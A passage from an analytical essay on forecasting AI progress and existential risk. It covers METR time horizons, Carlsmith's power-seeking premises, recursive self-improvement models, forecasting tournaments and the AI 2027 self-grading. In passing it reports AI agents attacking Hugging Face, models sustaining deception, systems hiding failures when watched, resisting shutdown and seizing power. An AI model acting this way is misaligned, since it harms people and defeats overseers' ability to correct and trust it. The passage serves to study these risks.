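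The comparison with real work is also complicated because METR's human testers are like new hires who have never seen the project, while a company's own researchers know their code. Naam reports estimates that an expert familiar with the field could be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an insider 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's testers over two hours, and work that takes an insider 2,000 hours is a much harder target than work that takes a newcomer that long.

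Finally, the doubling time may change. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. If each takes 10% longer, they take 38 months. In the first case, the curve would reach an infinite horizon after 40 months, which can't literally happen but is what some economists mean by an intelligence explosion. METR found that a steady exponential fits its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates in this way. That is good evidence about the past, but it can't rule out a change in the trend once AI systems do much of the research.

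### Carlsmith's six premises

Risk estimates can diverge in the same way. The best-known step-by-step calculation is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021. Carlsmith considered systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. He estimated the chance that each of six premises will be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are.

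| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
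| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising the probabilities of just the third and fifth premises from 40% to 57% would double his original estimate, so a change that large doesn't require a new worldview.

The product changes even more when all the premises move together. Someone who assigns 90% to each of six premises gets 53%, while someone who assigns 50% to each gets 1.6%, which is 34 times lower. The second person might consider every premise as likely to be true as false and never feel that they had dismissed any part of the argument.

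### Objections to multiplying the steps

Carlsmith makes each premise's probability conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying the probabilities is valid even though, as critics point out, the premises aren't independent. But people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true and to adjust their probabilities for the later ones as much as they should.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that controlling advanced AI is hard. If it is hard, each of six premises has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, every premise comes out at 50%, and multiplying those figures gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

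½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

If the first premise came true, that would be a sign that control is hard, so the forecaster should raise the probability of the second from 50% to 82%, and raise the later ones even more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, calls the general mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". He thinks that people who split an event into many stages rarely give any stage a probability close to 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

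The list may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, criminals could use an obedient AI system to make a biological weapon, whether or not Carlsmith's third premise is true. A second, unrelated route with a 5% chance would raise the total to nearly 10%. Carlsmith can reply that he was estimating only the risk from AI systems that seek power. The objection is stronger against readers who treat 5% as his estimate of all AI risk.

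The product of the steps' probabilities can also be too high if the argument omits a step the disaster requires, such as governments failing to shut the system down in time. Estimating the probability of disaster directly can help catch such errors. If the steps give 2% and the direct estimate is 20%, at least one of them is wrong, and looking for the reason is more informative than averaging the two.

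I put little trust in the product of six guesses as a measurement. The individual steps are more useful for comparing people's views. Two readers with final estimates of 5% and 50% can compare their guesses for each premise and find that they agree on the first two and differ mainly on the third.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

AI systems already write much of the code for their successors, but this need not lead to an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. In their model, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth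 in staff or computing power if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, the second term must then exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, which puts the product of the three terms at about 0.6, below the required 1, although they think the gain has been rising.

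That conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all parts of AI development. If this estimate replaced the tripling and nothing else changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. But OpenAI has sharply increased the share of its research computing that goes to coding agents. If total research effort is therefore growing more than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

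Sceptics' best argument is that bottlenecks will limit how much AI can speed up AI research. AI companies have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. If AI agents produce ten times as many ideas but the company can test only twice as many, most of the extra ideas will have to wait. Similarly, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster. Those who expect an explosion can answer that better systems will also choose better experiments, learn more from each one, and take over the other half of the job. Nobody has measured well how far researchers can substitute for computing power, and one attempt that Cunningham and colleagues describe was inconclusive.

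In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that progress on the company's internal capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

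These findings deserve some weight because METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected substantial acceleration. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Staff surveys add little to these findings. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

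Anthropic redacted more than the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redactions removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations. So outsiders have responded very differently to the same short list of published results. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", and a sceptic as saying that the report is missing too much. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This needn't contradict METR on training compute, since a company can also spend money on staff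 and experiments.

OpenAI publishes more detail about its own work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam argues that OpenAI's data contradict forecasts of rapid takeoff, because the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than those forecasts imply. But his argument depends heavily on the choice of 80%. If we fit a curve like METR's to the figures in the table, treating each range of hours as its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points a month, and the 80%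 figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that both sides can be right about OpenAI. Agents are quickly getting better at long tasks that they used to fail almost every time, but they remain too unreliable to do short ones unsupervised.

The figures may also understate the improvement, if researchers give harder tasks to better agents.

Taken together, the company data make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, but they don't show that the process can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which fast progress isn't necessarily self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up. A company that adopts coding agents might double its speed once and then stay at the new pace. Distinguishing a one-time gain like this from self-amplification would require knowing whether each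 new generation of models adds more to research productivity than the last, and the published data are too sparse to show that.

### From checkable tasks to messy ones

Developers can train a system by trial and error on mathematics or coding because a computer can check the answers. Training it this way to choose a research direction is much harder, since it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Timelines and risk both depend partly on whether skill at the first kind of task carries over to the second.

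Both sides can cite METR's latest results. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on checkable work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

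The best argument for carry-over is that METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, although AI systems started from different levels. If judgement is improving at the same rate from a lower base, it is some number of doublings behind and will reach the same level later. The best argument against is that no law links progress in one field to progress in another. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, challenges the inference that general superintelligence would follow soon after AI research is automated. Cunningham and colleagues show how that inference could fail. In one version of their model, the abilities needed to improve algorithms speed up their own improvement while broader abilities lag behind, perhaps because there isn't enough data to learn them from.

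The categories "checkable" and "messy" seem too crude, given OpenAI's figures. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though a computer can test code. Forecasters may need to argue about particular tasks and which of them are essential to AI research.

### How fast firms adopt

If an AI system that could do most office work appeared tomorrow, firms would still have to buy it, reorganise around it, check its output and settle who is liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that these steps will take decades, as they did for electricity. Surveys so far support them. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over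 the previous three years. An essay in the newsletter Noahpinion even says that superintelligence is already here, but that the world is still much the same.

AI companies' revenue is the best evidence on the other side. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Customers presumably wouldn't pay so much more if they were getting nothing. But part of the acceleration comes from adding companies together. If one firm earns 90 and grows 3.5 times each year, and another earns 10 and grows 10 times each year, their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year and 5.1 times in the second, though neither firm has sped up. Todd recognises this effect and asks whether Anthropic can keep growing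 tenfold once it makes up most of the total.

Slow adoption of AI would delay economic change more than it would delay danger. If a few AI companies automate their own research, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would hold them back only by reducing the revenue that pays for their computers.

### How hard alignment is, and whether failures give warning

Carlsmith's third premise is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. The optimistic case is that developers will see small failures before large ones. A weak system that deceives its users or breaks out of a test does limited damage and gives its makers a reason to work on the problem and an example to study. There is some evidence that developers respond to such failures. OpenAI reports that documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026,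 with much of the growth coming after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

Pessimists answer that fixing visible failures may teach a system to hide them, and that the most important failures will come from systems that can detect when people are watching. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* argues that there could also be too little warning because a new and far more efficient kind of AI could emerge suddenly from an idea nobody has had yet. If so, we could learn little from today's language models about how the dangerous systems will behave, and the failures of 2026 would not be a reason for reassurance or alarm.

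Laboratory studies don't yet show which of these views is right. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) cites evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. But he points out that experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

The dispute about feedback also bears on how long people would have to act on a warning. Suppose that at the old rate of progress, two years would separate the first alarming failure from a system that nobody can control. At 1.9 times that rate, the gap would be about 13 months, and at three times, it would be eight months. Someone who thinks a working fix takes a year should be far more worried in the last case, even if their view of alignment hasn't changed.

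### Base rates or a causal model

Williams used the slow spread of earlier technologies as a base rate. Cunningham and colleagues provide one for research itself. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, past discoveries have not made new ones easy enough to sustain growth without ever more research effort. A forecaster who starts from a causal model replies that none of those industries produced something that could do the research.

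Both approaches have produced inaccurate forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra extrapolated from past trends and gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative, and by November the reported figure was about 40 hours. Causal models, by contrast, have overestimated progress. Naam says that the original "AI 2027" scenario implied AI systems would by now complete coding tasks that take people months, and that this is more than 100 times the length of task they can handle reliably in real work. His comparison is somewhat unfair, because "AI 2027" made its forecast on METR's scale and acknowledged that real work might differ. But AI systems don't yet have month-long horizons on METR's tasks either.

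Most people use both historical base rates and causal models, so much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each. Suppose history suggests a 2% chance of explosive change within ten years and a causal model suggests 40%. Someone who weights the two equally arrives at 21%, while someone who gives the model a weight of 10% arrives at about 6%. They could agree on every fact about AI and still differ by a factor of more than three, because one of them has seen many persuasive stories about the future turn out wrong. The best reason to trust a causal model more is that its risky predictions have come true. Some predictions based on METR's time horizons have, but only about how well AI systems do on tests. Predictions about AI takeover have no comparable record.

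### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these probabilities. They consider three ways to justify a forecast. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past extinctions from AI. The second is to calculate from well-tested laws, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but nobody has such laws for AI and society. The third is personal judgement, but nobody has a track record of forecasting events of this kind. They conclude that putting a number on a guess makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

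The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that a government values at $10 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if

½ × p × $10 trillion > $10 billion

or if p, the chance of the catastrophe, is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the chance is lower than that, whether or not any official has written down a figure. The reply is right that refusing to estimate isn't neutral. But it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate, and the implied figure is only as good as the assumption that the rule would halve the risk, which may be harder to defend than p itself. The example also shows that precision sometimes doesn't matter, since people at 1% and 25% should both accept the rule.

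Lohn proposes to keep the numbers but report ignorance separately. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls "Belief", is 1/6. The evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. "Plausibility" is everything that the evidence doesn't rule out, here 4/6. Someone who ignores the hidden sides would give a probability of 1/3.

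A single probability of AI catastrophe can hide how much evidence is behind it. Two experts might both say 25%. One thinks that catastrophe is mostly ruled out, with evidence worth 0.25 for it, 0.75 against it and no ignorance. The other thinks that almost nothing is ruled out, with evidence worth 0.001 for catastrophe, 0.003 against it and the remaining 0.996 assigned to ignorance.

Lohn's method doesn't overcome the objection about decisions, because a minister with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997 still has to approve or reject the rule. It is more helpful for deciding what to find out. The first expert has little reason to pay for more research, since new evidence is unlikely to change her estimate much, but the second should be willing to pay a great deal for it and should expect his 25% to change.

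## What forecasting tournaments found about persuasion and accuracy

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether months of discussion, with money at stake, could bring informed people closer together on the largest risks. *The Extinction Tournament*, from the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, says the hope was that experts, who knew the subjects, and superforecasters, who knew how to predict, would converge on good estimates. But neither group changed its estimates on AI much.

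### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

Participants began by forecasting alone and writing down their reasons. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organisers put superforecasters and experts into mixed teams, which argued in comment threads and wrote summaries of their arguments. Finally, each mixed team read another team's work. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and they could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

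The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. For example, a participant might put the risk of extinction at 15% but predict that the median superforecaster will say 1%. If that median is 0.4%, she scores better than someone who predicted 5%, regardless of what either of them believes about AI.

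The method assumes that people who understand a question well can also predict how other thoughtful people will answer it. Some evidence suggests that skill at predicting others' answers is associated with accuracy on short-range forecasts. But a participant earns no extra credit for knowing something that everyone else has missed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. This is only a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts' views about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts, so they may simply know one another's habits.

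### The medians, and how little they moved

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The tournament's often-quoted figure of about 3% for extinction from AI is the experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was one-eighth of that. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

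The gap can't be attributed to expertise alone. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. One commenter on the announcement points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange-sounding risks seriously.

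People also find very small probabilities hard to express. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. An institute employee expected this to matter less for the tournament's participants, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could distort a comparison between 0.38% and 3%.

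The groups disagreed less about how to allocate resources. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### The arguments each side recorded

Participants with low estimates doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI without another breakthrough, and noted that earlier predictions of imminent AGI had failed. Their most common argument about extinction was that killing almost everyone is extremely difficult. For example, about two million people live in the Sahara, and an AI system would have little reason to hunt down uncontacted tribes. They also expected people to fight back, regulate AI once it became dangerous, and keep it away from nuclear weapons.

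Forecasters with high estimates pointed to abilities that had appeared in language models without anyone programming them. They thought an AI system might improve itself faster than people could respond, and then design a pathogen or a weapon that nobody has imagined. They thought it could also kill people as a side effect of pursuing another goal, and one team gave the example of a system that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding. Forecasters in this group also expected companies and armies to hand over control willingly, because AI would be faster or more profitable than keeping people in charge.

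The argument about remote populations explains surprisingly little of the disagreement. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough probability that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, kills nearly everyone:

superforecasters: 0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18%

domain experts: 3 / 12 = 25%

These are ratios of medians, so they don't describe any particular person's views. Still, the groups seem to agree fairly closely about how hard it would be to kill the survivors if AI killed a tenth of humanity. They disagree much more about whether AI will kill that many people.

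### Why the discussion changed so few minds

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more on questions about the distant future because no result would come in to prove them wrong. They also observe that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

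The extreme forecasts could have a more innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people should expect an ordinary 2024 and a very dangerous 2100. This doesn't explain as well why the forecasters misjudged other people's views, though they could have done so because they talked mostly to people with the same worries.

The format probably made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describe waiting more than a week for a reply and working with about a dozen mostly anonymous users. One had forgotten the details by the time a reply came, and another had kept wanting to set up calls. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions each. One superforecaster felt that discussion had become unproductive after a couple of weeks, and would have preferred to spend the time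 on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

So the tournament is good evidence that written exchanges across many questions change few minds about AI risk. It is much weaker evidence about small groups focused on a single dispute, a format the institute tried next.

### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

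| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

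The experts were closer every time, but they too had given each of these results less than a 50% chance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows a similar pattern for spending on the largest training runs. Experts of all kinds put the current cost at $60 million, matching the research group Epoch AI's estimate, while superforecasters put it at $35 million. But the experts expected spending to grow by at most about 20% a year and the superforecasters by at most 11%, both below the low end of Epoch's range, 34%.

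The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have forecast AI progress well but been too optimistic about hydrogen.

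Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't occur.

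The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that extends the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy gave little reason to side with either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

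### LEAP's early results

The institute's later expert panel, LEAP, has had little time to build a record. Its clearest miss so far is on hard programming problems, where GPT-5.2 soon reached the score that the median expert had expected for 2030. But the set contained only 15 problems, according to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on that survey. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total.

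With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with an underlying success rate of about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still too low, because the question depends on the best score achieved. But the score is weak evidence that AI reached the level of ability the experts forecast for 2030 four years early.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In a survey about AI in 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also finds that forecasters overshot, and finds little reason in this for them as a group to change their views. People who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher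 benchmark scores, but one belief doesn't require the other, since some people doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

### How the authors of "AI 2027" graded themselves

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario of AI progress through 2027. In it, AI systems take over coding and then research, and superintelligence follows within the year. The scenario includes enough numbers that anyone can check it.

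In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario, and concluded that reality was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple calculation turns such a figure into a date:

expected date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the event in the scenario) / pace

The takeoff in the scenario begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin 32 months after publication, in December 2027.

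The grade depends heavily on the averaging method. The 65% figure gives equal weight to categories such as revenue and coding ability. If every prediction counts separately, the median pace is 84%, and the takeoff would start in May 2027. The graders prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 separate predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than measures of what AI can do.

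The accuracy of individual predictions varied even more. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew at the pace predicted by AI 2027's underlying model, but at 66% of the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error.

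Some of the shortfall came from a change in the starting point. After publication, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, so the speedup at the end of 2025 looked much like what they had originally estimated for the beginning. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the grade that August, putting the pace at 70 to 90%, with 75% as the central figure. Progress may have caught up somewhat, but the new assessment also left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench, so we can't tell from the two grades how much progress sped up.

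The AI Futures Project also acknowledged errors that a single speed can't capture. The scenario said China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not, and a survey used to measure how much the public cares about AI showed no increase. The project called the second error its biggest predictive error, though it suspected that it had chosen a poor measure.

Three months later, the same scenario looked too slow in one respect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. They wrote the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. They now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while Mowshowitz puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%.

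The project graded its own predictions, which creates an incentive to grade generously, and the grading involved many judgement calls. But the project published the predictions in advance and listed its misses, so readers can recalculate the grade with different weights. Most people who argue about AI timelines have published much less that critics can check.

### From short-range accuracy to long-range trust

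Much of Kokotajlo's reputation comes from "What 2026 Looks Like", his 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right, and offers this as a reason to take the newer scenario seriously. It lists a few misses, including a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen and an AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy that came three years earlier than he predicted.

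Such a record may reflect selection. If 100 people each published a scenario with a 5% chance of looking prescient, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would look prescient, and we would hear about that person. Kokotajlo's success is unlikely to be pure luck, because he made many specific predictions and few others tried. But his record covers only AI's abilities and uses, not whether advanced AI would seize power.

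The tournament's four AI results can be weighed more exactly. For each one, divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would show how strongly the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

Someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the four results were far from independent, since they all depended on how quickly language models would improve. If they really count as only one result, a fairer figure is the typical ratio for a single result, about 3 to 1. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, so the experts deserve more trust than the superforecasters on the pace of AI progress.

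Agreeing on timelines would not settle the disagreement about extinction risk. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance. Without it, the same people had given extinction from AI a 0.225% chance. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption therefore more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate but left it at one-sixth of the experts'.

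The institute also asked both groups to assume instead that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. That brought the experts' figure to 3% and left the superforecasters' at 1%. These comparisons are rough, since only about 20 domain experts answered and the conditional questions covered extinction from any cause. Under both assumptions, though, much of the disagreement remains even when the groups agree about timing, so further surprises about AI's abilities would not remove it.

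Forecasters also cannot build a direct track record on extinction. Suppose there were many separate risks like AI, and one forecaster gave each a 3% chance of causing extinction while another gave each 0.38%. About 112 of these risks would have to pass without causing extinction before the evidence favoured the second forecaster by 20 to 1. There is only one AI transition, and nobody could score the forecasts if it caused extinction.

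Forecasters can still make checkable predictions about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as AI systems deceiving their operators or resisting being switched off, though this is currently harder than predicting benchmark scores. One reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objects that it could grade claims about revenue and coding strictly, while claims about whether a model is aligned can't be tested until something goes badly wrong. This overstates the difficulty, because a failed safety test is also evidence. But a model may pass only because the test was too easy, so a pass supports an optimist much less than a correct revenue forecast supports someone who predicted growth.

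The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. The institute will then be able to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk from those who aren't. That would be a better test than the one in 2025, because the superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within about two years, and because 2030 is far enough away for a forecaster's general picture of AI to matter more than current trends.

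## Whether a non-expert can judge between disagreeing experts

Most people who have to act on AI forecasts will never build a model of AI progress or enter a forecasting tournament. For example, a town councillor who has to vote on a training budget next month might hear one computer scientist predict that AI will automate most office work by 2030 and another predict that this will take until the 2060s. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The councillor has no opinions about machine learning that she trusts enough to use in judging between the two predictions, and she can't become an expert before the vote.

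Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that might provide similar checks on intellectual expertise: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each side, the competing experts' credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

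The novice hopes to find an expert in the strong sense, someone who holds many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can use them to answer new ones. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows only the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. Kokotajlo and Narayanan are both experts on AI timelines in the weak sense. But they expect very different futures, so at least one of them must be badly wrong, and possibly nobody is an expert on the date of AGI in the strong sense.

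### Arguments that a novice can't check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. The councillor can check that seven doublings turn 16 hours into about 2,000, but not whether METR's tasks resemble office work or whether the recent doubling time will last. Similarly, she can multiply the six probabilities in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, but she can't tell whether 40% is reasonable for the third.

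A non-expert who could verify an expert's premises and see that they support the conclusion would have what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. Even specialists often lack it on AI timelines. For example, a computer science professor who reads METR's report on Anthropic is still a novice about what the company redacted.

In indirect argumentative justification, a novice judges experts by how they argue. Suppose one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. The novice can't judge the answers, but she can infer that the first expert probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman considers this evidence reasonable but inconclusive, and distinguishes it from mere skill at debating.

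A non-expert can judge a debate between experts most easily when one side runs out of replies, which seldom happens when the subject is AI. In the argument over whether a shortage of computing power will hold back automated research, for example, each side has heard the other's points many times. After a few exchanges, a non-expert can tell that both speakers know the subject, but not which of them is right.

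She might then be tempted to favour the speaker who answers more quickly and smoothly. Goldman thinks that fluency can be a sign of expertise, but a much weaker one, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. Bayes' rule shows how weak it can be. If a speaker's claim starts with even odds of being true,

odds after hearing a fluent defence = P(fluent | claim is true) / P(fluent | claim is false)

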